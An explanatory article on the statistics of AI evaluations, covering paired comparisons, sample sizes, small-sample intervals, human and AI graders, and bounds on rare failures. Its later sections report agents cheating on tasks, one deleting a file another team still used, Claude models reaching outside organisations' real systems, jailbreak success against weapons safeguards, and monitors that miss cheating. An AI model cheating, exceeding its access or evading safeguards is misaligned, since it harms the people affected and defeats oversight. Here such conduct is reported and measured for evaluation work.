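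Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the average score, because the evaluator is then measuring a different way of using the model. If the model's chances of being right at temperature 1 are spread evenly across questions between one third and 1, it scores 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0.

Lowering a model's temperature can change its score without reducing the total noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, Wang found more prediction noise than data noise at temperature 0.8 and the reverse at 0.2, but the total was about the same. When Bjarnason and colleagues lowered the temperature of the coding model DeepSWE-preview from 1 to 0, its score with one scaffold fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Another model, Devstral-2, scored about the same at both of its temperature settings. The spread between runs did not shrink for any of the agents.

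Even at temperature 0, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this mainly to how servers group requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A busy server processes more requests together, which can change the order of the additions and occasionally the most probable token. An agent can then take a different path.

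Many evaluators can no longer set the temperature anyway. OpenRouter (2026), a service that gives access to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores, and users in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* report that those models reject it. For short answers, Miller prefers to score the probability that the model gives to the correct token, which removes prediction noise without changing the model's behaviour. This does not work when the model reasons at length before answering, and according to an error message quoted in another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, OpenAI's reasoning models do not supply these probabilities. For such models, evaluators have to run each question several times and average the results.

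## How many questions and repeated runs does it take to tell two models apart?

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 1,000 questions once, and A scores 80% and B 77%. If they had answered separate sets of questions, the 3-point difference would have a standard error of 1.8 points and a p-value of about 10%. Because they answered the same questions, an evaluator can also count the questions that only one of them got right.

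| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 705 | 95 |
| A wrong | 65 | 135 |

The models agree on 840 questions, so the entire 3-point difference comes from the other 160, of which A answers 95 correctly and B answers 65. On any one question the difference in score is 1, 0 or −1, and its variance is the share of disagreements minus the square of the average difference, or 0.160 − 0.0009 = 0.159. The standard error is then 1.26 points and the p-value is about 2%, so the result is now significant without any more data.

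### The gain from pairing

The general rule for a paired comparison is

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is positive when the two models tend to get the same questions right. In the example, the variances for a single question are 0.160 and 0.177 and the covariance is 0.089, so pairing cuts the variance of the difference roughly in half. An unpaired comparison ignores the covariance, so it overstates the noise.

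Miller illustrates this with two fictional models. Galleon scores 2.5 points higher than Dreadnought on MATH, a mathematics test with 5,000 questions, but 3.1 points lower on HumanEval, a programming test with 164, and 2.7 points lower on the multilingual test MGSM. The paired standard errors are 0.7, 2.1 and 1.7 points respectively, so only Galleon's lead on MATH is statistically significant, even though Dreadnought won the other two tests by wider margins.

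Pairing requires each model's result on every question, and many leaderboards publish only the totals. Pairing also does not remove prediction noise. Under Wang's model of success rates, two runs of the same model with a score of 80% would disagree on about 16% of questions, as often as A and B do in the example. Many of those 160 disagreements may therefore be due to chance, which repeated runs can average out.

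### Miller's formula

Miller's sample-size formula covers both pairing and repeated runs:

n = [z(α/2) + z(β)]² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here n is the number of questions and δ is the true difference to detect. The squared bracket is the usual multiplier, 7.85 for a 5% threshold and 80% power. The term σ_A² is the prediction variance of model A's answers, and K_A is the number of times A answers each question; σ_B² and K_B are the same quantities for model B. The term ω² is the data noise that remains after pairing. It measures how much the gap between the two models' success rates varies from question to question, so it would be zero if A were better by exactly 3 points on every question.

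In the first example, Miller assumes that ω² is 1/9 and that there is no prediction noise, and wants to detect a difference of 3 percentage points. The formula gives 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.0009, or about 969 questions. Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000.

Miller's derivation contains a slip. It assumes that each model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives each a variance of 1/12, and that their correlation is 0.5. Then ω² is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, not the 1/9 in the derivation, and the required number of questions is 727. A value of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. Both correlations are guesses, so the advice hardly changes.

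The assumption of no prediction noise matters much more, and it does not hold for models that reason at length before answering. The next table keeps ω² at 1/9 but sets each model's prediction variance to 1/6, as in Miller's other examples.

| Answers per question from each model | Questions needed to detect 3 points | Total answers from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,880 | 3,880 |
| 2 | 2,420 | 4,840 |
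| 4 | 1,700 | 6,800 |
| 10 | 1,260 | 12,600 |
| Unlimited | 969 | Unlimited |

With one answer per question, the evaluation needs four times the number of questions Miller gives. Repeating each question reduces the number of questions needed but raises the total number of answers.

If the number of questions is fixed, the same formula gives the minimum detectable effect. For 198 questions, Miller finds that increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten reduces this minimum from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Even unlimited runs would only reduce it to 6.6 points, because repeated runs don't remove data noise. Detecting a smaller effect requires more questions or two models with more similar strengths.

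### Pairing and averaging together

Wang's example is HumanEval, with its 164 questions and two models that each score about 50%.

| Method | Standard error of the difference (points) | Difference needed for significance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 | 8 |
| Paired | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Averaging repeated runs or pairing results by question helps only modestly alone, but together they reduce the difference needed to tell two models apart to between a third and a fifth of its original size. Averaging removes the prediction noise, and pairing removes most of the data noise. If each kind of noise makes up about half of the variance, removing just one reduces the standard error by only about 30%, because the standard error is the square root of the variance.

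These are the differences an evaluator has to observe. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 40% larger, which brings it to roughly 16 points for the unpaired test and 3 to 6 points with both methods.

Averaging over repeated attempts helps most when the two models are closely related. Wang compares two versions of a model trained from the same starting point. In a paired comparison with one attempt at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, they differed by 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. Averaging over five consecutive training snapshots of each model raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. Because data noise was only about a sixth of prediction noise in this comparison, Wang calculates that averaging 36 attempts at each problem would make it possible to detect an effect about a quarter the size of the smallest one detectable with a single attempt.

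Bjarnason and colleagues calculated in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point gain about 36. A standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs gives the same numbers, since 7.85 × 2 × 1.5² / 2² is about 9 for the 2-point gain. Comparing two agents on 500 problems therefore takes about 9,000 attempts to detect a 2-point gain and 36,000 to detect a 1-point gain.

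That calculation includes only prediction noise, so nine runs are enough to detect a 2-point gain on these 500 problems, but not necessarily on software problems in general. *Identical Runs, Different Results* reports 52 runs of each pairing on a single task. Those runs can show a lot about how consistent an agent is on that task, but very little about how it would do on another.

### A paired test for hidden biases

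*Biases in the Blind Spot*, the study of biases that models do not mention in their reasoning, uses paired comparisons throughout. It gave seven models applications for jobs, loans and university places, each in two versions that differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's gender. It then counted the pairs in which the model accepted one version and rejected the other, and used McNemar's test to check whether these differences went mostly in one direction. The calculation is the same as for the 160 disagreements between models A and B.

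For example, adding fluent Spanish to a CV raised the rate at which the model QwQ-32B chose candidates for interview by 4 percentage points, over 1,175 pairs. The paired p-value was about 6 in 10 million, which implies that the decision changed in fewer than 100 pairs and that more than three changes favoured the Spanish speaker for every one that didn't. But the researchers calculated their confidence intervals as if the two versions had gone to separate groups. The interval for this result is 0.3 to 7.7 points, which barely excludes zero, while the paired p-value implies a standard error less than half as large. Ignoring the pairing is why a third of the study's intervals include zero even though every paired test was significant.

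The study also reports a minimum detectable effect of about 4 to 5 points, with 80% power and 1,000 to 2,000 pairs. This is based on a significance threshold of roughly 0.1% instead of 5%, because the researchers tested many attributes on each model. The effects they found, using 766 to 2,500 pairs, ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 points with a median of 3.1, so most were below this minimum.

Part of the explanation is that the power calculation assumes the decision changes in 20% of pairs, while the observed rate was between 5% and 20%. At 5%, the minimum detectable effect is half as large. Some of the smaller effects also probably reached significance partly by luck. The reported effect sizes are more likely to be too high than too low, because strict thresholds select the larger estimates. The study describes them as lower bounds because its thresholds discard borderline cases, but that causes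 it to miss real biases, not to understate the ones it reports.

### What current benchmarks can detect

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) gave an early warning about low statistical power in language-model research in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. They found that several test sets in GLUE, then a popular collection of language tasks, were too small to give adequate power for most attempted comparisons with the best existing model.

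Many benchmarks are still small. The next table shows the minimum detectable effect for one run of each model, calculated as 2.8 times the paired standard error, which is close to √(p(1 − p)/n) by Wang's rule.

| Benchmark | Questions | Both models near 50% | Near 80% | Near 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | under 100 | over 14 points | over 11 | over 8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
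| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (880-task version) | 880 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

The figures assume independent questions, so they are optimistic for SWE-bench Verified, where many tasks come from the same repository.

Developers often announce smaller improvements than these. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that reported gains of 2 to 3 points on SWE-bench Verified may be noise. If two agents each solve about 80% of its problems, comparing one run of each gives about 20% power to detect a true difference of 2 points and 39% power to detect one of 3 points. With so little power, a statistically significant result would probably exaggerate the difference.

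Gaps on leaderboards can be smaller still. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of one model at 78.3% and another at 77.5%. Detecting a true difference of 0.8 points takes about 21,000 questions by Wang's rule. The paper proposes that leaderboards report the number of questions they have divided by the number needed to detect the gap. A benchmark with 500 questions would have a ratio of about 0.02 for this gap.

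Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found statistical support for the higher rank in only three. A model's exact rank therefore carries little information. The leaderboard may still separate models that are further apart, since ranking many models by score puts nearly tied ones next to each other.

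Once models solve some of an agent benchmark's tasks on some attempts, their scores vary by chance as they would on any other test, and the usual sample sizes apply. Some people defend small agent benchmarks because the tasks are too hard to solve by luck. Wang accepts this argument for a famous open problem, where a single success would be convincing.

Repeated runs can improve the figures in the table. Suppose two models each score 80% on a 500-question test, and data noise is half as large as prediction noise (on MATH500 it was typically less than half). Five runs of each model would reduce the minimum detectable effect from 5 points to about 3, and unlimited runs would reduce it to about 2.2.

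### More questions or more runs?

If suitable questions already exist and only the runs cost money, an evaluator should use every question once before repeating any, because repeats don't reduce data noise. But writing and checking a good question can cost far more than running it.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, work out the best number of runs when both cost money. If a new question costs c_q and a run costs c_r, a budget B pays for B/(c_q + K × c_r) questions with K runs each. The variance of the score is then

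(data variance + prediction variance / K) × (c_q + K × c_r) / B

Raising K makes the first bracket smaller and the second larger. The product is smallest when

K = √[(prediction variance / data variance) × (c_q / c_r)]

Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, running each problem five times under each of two prompts. The prediction variance was only about 0.28 times the data variance, partly because models solved or failed a problem on all five runs in about 80% of cases. For a fixed budget, repeating problems therefore improved precision only if a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs per problem were the best choice only if it cost about 88 times as much. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the typical model and 23% for the least consistent one.

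These results are for a single model's score at a fairly low sampling temperature of 0.3. For a paired comparison, the formula uses the noise in the difference between the two models' scores, where most of the data noise cancels. The ratio of the variances is then at least 4 for typical pairs of models on MATH500, and about 36 for Wang's two versions of the same model. If a new question costs ten times as much as running both models on it once, the best number of runs is 1 or 2 for Zhou and colleagues' single scores, about 6 for the typical pair and about 19 for the two versions.

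Long agent tasks justify fewer repeated runs per task because each run is expensive. Suppose an evaluator has $100,000 to compare two agents that each succeed about half the time. Assume that creating a task costs $500, running both agents on it once costs $100, and the ratio of the variances is 4.

| Runs of each task by each agent | Tasks the budget allows | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
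|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 143 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 111 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 67 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 40 | 10.9 |

Four or five runs per task are best, but anything from two to ten is nearly as good. If each run of both agents cost $1,000 instead, the best number would be one or two. If 1,000 suitable tasks already existed, the evaluator could spend the whole $100,000 running each once, and the minimum detectable effect would fall to 4.4 points. With an existing benchmark of 500 tasks, each run twice, the minimum would be 4.9 points.

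A few repeats are useful even when they hardly improve precision, because an evaluator with one run per question cannot separate prediction noise from data noise. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) repeated only some of the tasks. They estimated a model's average score over five runs of each of 880 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, using only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. They ran every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. If the two runs of a task rarely disagree, the missing runs would probably have given the same results too, so the confidence interval can be narrower. Compared with choosing 1,100 runs at random, which would leave out about 200 tasks altogether, this design gave narrower intervals in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%. The intervals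 apply only to those 880 tasks, not to programming in general.

Evaluators can also give some questions more runs than others. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need a theory of capability, recommends Neyman allocation, a method from survey sampling that gives each question runs in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. A question that a model gets right half the time gets five times as many runs as one it gets right 99% of the time. Evaluators have to estimate the standard deviations from a pilot, which can mislead them if it is small. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time, three pilot runs will all give the same result about 73% of the time, and the evaluator would then wrongly conclude that the question needs no more runs.

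*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that monitors results as they come in and stops sampling once the estimates are precise enough. On an evaluation of 200 questions with ten planned runs each, it avoided 57% to 97% of the planned trials, depending on the setting, and reached equivalent overall conclusions.

### How many human graders?

Some evaluations have no answer key and rely on people to judge, for example, whether a comment is toxic. People disagree, so an evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between more items and more ratings per item.

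Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated this choice in *Forest vs Tree*, a study by Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology. They fitted a statistical model to several sets of human ratings and used it to generate new ratings and responses from two AI models, one of which they made worse by adding noise. They then looked for the smallest total number of ratings that gave a p-value of 5% or less, and the best number of raters per item within that total. The table gives the best number of raters per item, with the total number of ratings in brackets.

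| Ratings | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 1 (2,500) | 120 (1,000) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1 (1,000) | 80 (500) |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries | 2 (2,500) | 140 (1,000) |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 1 (250) | 40 (250) |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 100 (500) | 240 (250) |

Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common response matches the raters' most common response. Total variation compares the full spread of the model's responses with that of the raters. If 60% of people find one comment toxic and 90% find another toxic, only total variation reflects the difference. A single rater gives no information about the spread, so total variation needs many raters per item.

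*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary written for Google, concludes that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few and that evaluators often need more than ten. That fits the results for total variation, but for accuracy, one or two raters were best in four of the five cases. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that rating n documents once gave more stable rankings than rating n/2 documents twice.

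Even for total variation, there is reason to be cautious about the large numbers of raters. With 140 raters per item, a thousand ratings cover only about seven items, and the last row of the table covers just one. So few items can be enough in the simulation because the added noise affects every item, so the worse model tends to be worse everywhere and the data noise in the comparison is small. Differences between real models vary more from item to item. Pandita and colleagues did not check their results against newly collected ratings because they could not afford to. When they looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest p-value, the best number of raters for total variation was between one and eight.

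The simulation also treats every rating as independent, but in practice the same person rates many items and may be consistently strict or lenient. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that allowing for this raises p-values, so evaluators need larger budgets to get significant results.

When AI models do the grading, different judges favour different systems, according to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026). Adding judges reduces the resulting error, but adding questions does not. An evaluator who has a single judge grade 10,000 answers may therefore measure that judge's preferences very precisely, rather than which system is better.

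## What can be learned from few trials, or from no failures at all?

If a model completes 100 runs of a safety test without a failure, its measured failure rate is 0%. The usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), then gives zero, so the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if 100 clean runs proved that the model never fails. With one failure in 100 runs, the interval runs from −1% to 3%, although a failure rate can't be negative.

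The formula goes wrong because it uses the measured rate to estimate the noise. If the true failure rate is 1%, 100 runs will contain no failures 37% of the time, and the formula will then give a margin of error of zero.

Small tests are common because good questions are expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the example of CUAD, a test of contract reading whose 510 labelled documents cost an estimated $2 million. MLE Bench, which tests machine-learning skills, has 75 tasks. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent trials follow a bell curve.)

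### Better intervals for small samples

The Wilson interval tests each candidate rate using that rate's own noise. It includes every rate p that satisfies

|measured rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

When n trials produce no failures, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval for the true failure rate p is 3.84/(n + 3.84). For 100 trials, that limit is 3.7%.

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. It excludes a high failure rate only if that rate would produce as few failures as were observed, or fewer, less than 2.5% of the time. It excludes a low rate only if that rate would produce at least as many failures as were observed less than 2.5% of the time. If 100 runs produce no failures, the upper limit is 3.6%, because at that rate 100 runs would have no failures about 2.5% of the time.

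A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which is how plausible each failure rate was before the test. The simplest prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After the test, the rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + failures and 1 + successes, as if the evaluator had seen one extra failure and one extra success. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in the middle 95% of that distribution, which is how many people wrongly interpret a 95% confidence interval.

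The table compares the 95% intervals from 100 runs.

| Method | No failures | 1 failure | 10 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0% to 0% | −1.0% to 3.0% | 4.1% to 15.9% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| Exact | 0% to 3.6% | 0.03% to 5.4% | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.03% to 3.6% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 5.6% to 17.5% |

The choice between the last three hardly matters here. The uniform prior is strange for safety failures, though, because it assigns a 50% probability to the model failing more than half the time. Someone with good reason to expect rare failures could get a lower interval by choosing a different prior, but would have to defend that choice.

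Bowyer and colleagues simulated many evaluations to measure how often each kind of interval contains the true value. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly from 0% to 100%, and for each one they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also contained it less often than they should. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals did well even in small samples, and they recommend either. The exact interval tends to be wider than necessary.

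They call the failure of the usual intervals "fairly catastrophic". The shortfall averages only 2.5 points over all possible accuracies, but most of those are far from 0% and 100%, and the shortfall is larger near these extremes. With a failure rate of 1% and 100 runs, the usual interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contain it 92% of the time and the exact interval 98%, so an evaluator who must not understate a rare risk has a reason to prefer the exact interval.

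Small samples are even harder to analyze when groups of questions share a source. In the simulations with such clusters, confidence intervals based on the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends also had incorrect coverage in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues again prefer a Bayesian model, because it can give each cluster its own success rate.

### Small samples and AI judges

*evalstats*, a software package for analysing AI evaluations, chooses among such methods automatically. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, bases the package's choices on simulations of tests with fewer than 100 items and also warns against bootstrap intervals. The package reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items.

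Arawjo worries more about the use of AI models as judges. Researchers often check that a judge agrees with human raters on a small sample, then run statistical tests on the judge's scores as if people had given them. This produces too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk is highest when the judge agrees with people almost perfectly, probably because such a judge adds little random noise, so even a slight bias towards one system's style looks statistically significant.

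The remedy is prediction-powered inference, which uses a sample of human grades to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. In its simplest form,

corrected rate = judge's rate on all runs + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the checked runs

Suppose a judge flags 20 of 1,000 runs as failures, or 2%. People check a random 100 of the 1,000 runs and find three failures, of which the judge caught one. Correcting for the two it missed adds 2 percentage points, so the estimate becomes 4%. Its standard error is about 1.5 points, compared with 1.7 points from the 100 human grades alone. The other 900 runs add little because the correction depends on the two missed failures. Two is also too few for the usual standard error to be reliable.

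Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its grades and human grades is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if the squared correlation is below 0.2. In this example, the squared correlation is 0.33. The minimum of 15 items also applies to human grades, but 15 would be very few for a failure that occurs in 3% of runs, since nearly two thirds of samples that size would contain no failures.

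### The rule of three

An evaluator who has seen no failures mainly needs an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, and bounding it at 0.1% takes about 3,000. Even 14 clean runs, one short of the *evalstats* minimum, rule out rates above about 19%. (The exact interval in the table has a slightly higher limit because it is two-sided and allows only 2.5% for this kind of error, which turns the 3 into 3.7.)

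The bound is only an upper limit on the failure rate. A model that completes 300 runs without a failure may have a failure rate of 1%, 0.01% or zero, and the test cannot distinguish these rates well. The rule also assumes that runs are independent, so 300 runs spread over 25 scenarios may justify only a much weaker bound.

The upper bound on the true failure rate is 3 divided by the number of runs when there are no failures. The 3 rises to 4.7 with one failure and 6.3 with two, so one failure in 3,000 runs gives an upper bound of 0.16%.

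A test that permits no failures is therefore hard to pass. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model's failure rate is below 0.1%, and the true rate is 0.05%. The model would get through 3,000 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 0.007%, less than a tenth of the bound. The developer can instead plan a longer test that allows some failures. With about 19,400 runs and up to 12 failures allowed, a model with a rate of 0.05% passes roughly 80% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% passes only 5% of the time.

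Comparing two low failure rates takes more runs than bounding one. By the two-proportion formula, telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500 runs of each model, almost eight times the 3,000 failure-free runs that bound a single rate at 0.1%. The bound requires only enough runs to expect about three failures if the rate were 0.1%. The comparison requires enough to expect about 71 failures across both models, as does any test for the halving of a rare risk.

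When two models have done the same large number of runs and one has no failures, the difference between them is statistically significant at the 5% level only if the other has failed at least six times. If the models were equally safe, each failure would be equally likely to come from either one, so five failures would all come from the same model one time in 16, which is a p-value of about 6%.

### From test runs to millions of uses

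A developer may test a model a few thousand times before people use it millions of times. The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses, so a rate too low for the test to detect can still produce many failures.

| Clean test runs | Upper bound on the rate | Failures per million uses at that rate | Chance that a true rate of 1 in 10,000 shows up in the test |
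|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 95% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 | almost 100% |

To show with 95% confidence that a million uses will cause no more than one failure on average, a developer using this method needs three million test runs without a failure, which is three times the number of uses.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity runs from its own tests and found three incidents in which Claude models reached outside organisations' real systems. That is about 21 incidents per million runs, with an exact 95% interval from 4 to 62. A test of 3,000 similar runs would have had a 6% chance of including at least one incident.

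These conversions assume that the test runs resemble real use, so the Anthropic rate would not carry over to agents with more or less access to outside systems. The conversions also assume that the evaluator notices every failure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an automated monitor that searches records of agents' work for cheating. The institute treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor catches a share s of all failures, then n runs with no detected failures give an upper bound of 3/(s × n) on the true rate. If it catches half of them, 3,000 runs with no detected failures give an upper bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

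Some users also deliberately try to make a model fail. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that include attempts to get help with chemical weapons. Against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, each attempt had a 1.4% chance of success. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Persistent attackers may do better, since *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan also found that such safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

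The expected number of failures also leaves out how bad each one is. An agent fails if it returns results in the wrong format or if it deletes a company's database, but a hundred failures of the first kind per million uses may be tolerable when one of the second kind is not. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity alongside the average.

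### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

The rule of three uses only whether each run failed. An evaluator can learn more by estimating how likely each query is to cause a failure. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from this probability, which they call the query's elicitation probability. An evaluator can estimate it by repeating the query many times or, if the failure consists of writing a specific text, by multiplying together the probabilities that the model gives to each token of that text. With the second method, an evaluator can measure a chance of one in a hundred million without seeing the failure.

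Most queries have a negligible chance of causing a failure, so the danger comes from the few most likely to cause one. Jones and colleagues found that the highest failure probability among a sample of queries rises predictably as the sample grows. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the share of queries above a given score falls roughly exponentially as that score increases. The highest score therefore rises by a constant amount each time the number of queries grows by a constant factor.

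Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁸ chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent halved when the number of queries grew a hundredfold. Halving is a fixed step on this scale, so the exponent should halve again with each further hundredfold increase. The forecast is therefore 10⁻², or 1%, for the riskiest of a million queries, and 10% for the riskiest of 100 million. An evaluator who ran each of the 10,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures and get an upper bound of 0.03% on the average failure rate, which would not show that some queries in a larger set might fail 10% of the time.

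Jones and colleagues applied the method to behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking actions to gain power. It could predict failures in samples up to a thousand times as large as those tested. This is a large improvement on waiting for failures to happen, but it depends on the trend continuing. If only a particular phrase triggers a fault, no trend would appear until somebody tried that phrase. The riskiest of a million ordinary queries may also be a poor guide to what people will find when they deliberately search for ways around a model's safeguards.

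The method is also harder to apply to agents. Many different sequences of actions can end in the same failure, so an evaluator has no single text whose probability can be calculated. Evaluators can instead repeat each task, but 1,000 repeats without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.3% on that task.

Evaluators can also test risky cases more often than they occur in real use and then adjust for the difference. Statisticians call the general method importance sampling. Suppose one real request in 1,000 concerns a dangerous topic. A random sample of 3,000 requests would include about three on that topic. If the evaluator instead tests 3,000 requests on the topic and finds no failures, the failure rate on the topic is probably below 0.1%. Requests on the topic would then cause fewer than one failure per million requests overall.

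That bound is as strong as three million random runs would give, but it applies only to failures on the chosen topic. The other 999 requests in every 1,000 remain untested, and a fault nobody thought to look for there could cause far more failures.

### How often do agents cheat?

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, the lowest of 20 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%.

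The precision of these figures is uncertain because Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, but not how many variants there were. One variant per scenario would make 125 runs per model. The true number must be higher, because with 125 equally weighted runs every score would be a multiple of 0.8%, and 4.1% is not. The table gives Wilson intervals for 125 runs and for 500, which would mean four variants per scenario. Both intervals treat all runs as independent.

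| Reported cheating rate | 95% interval, 125 runs | 95% interval, 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 0.1% to 4.4% | 0.3% to 2.0% |
| 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) | 1.8% to 9.2% | 2.7% to 6.2% |
| 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 4.4% to 14.1% | 5.9% to 10.7% |

The 125-run column is probably more accurate, even though it understates the number of runs. The published interval for Claude Opus 5.5 goes from 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as one from 140 independent runs. If Gray Swan ran many more than 140, the interval is probably this wide because runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results.

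Because the score is an average over 25 scenarios, replacing a few of them could change a low score considerably. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. One that always cheated in a single scenario would score 4%, and one that always cheated in two would score 8%.

If the scores of 0.8%, 4.1% and 8.0% came from one, five and ten cheats in 125 independent runs each, an exact test would distinguish the lowest from the highest, with a p-value of about 1%. The p-value would be 21% for the difference between 0.8% and 4.1%, and nearly 30% for the difference between 4.1% and 8.0%. A paired comparison might be more sensitive. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%, clearly cheats far more than any of these models, but the order of the best models is mostly guesswork. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, and reliably detecting a true difference of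 0.3 percentage points from GPT-6.2 Astra would take about 16,400 independent runs of each model.

Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because for a busy agent "a rate that looks small still adds up to frequent dishonest actions", as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 chances to cheat each day would cheat a little less than once a day. Given the interval from the 125 runs, it could cheat anywhere from about once a week to four times a day.

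Such a forecast also assumes that the agent's work resembles the test, and cheating rates vary a great deal between tests. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That was the lowest rate of any model tested, but well above the top of Gray Swan's interval for the same model. Chance in the choice of runs is unlikely to explain the gap. The two tests probably differ in their tasks or in what counts as cheating. Instructions can also change the rate. Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench researcher, told IT Brew that telling an agent to do its own work can sometimes limit cheating.

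## What does a finding of no difference show?

A model that completes 300 test runs without a failure may still fail once in a hundred runs, and a finding of no difference between two groups needs similar caution. Researchers who report "no significant difference" usually mean only that the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero, so readers also need to know what other values it includes.

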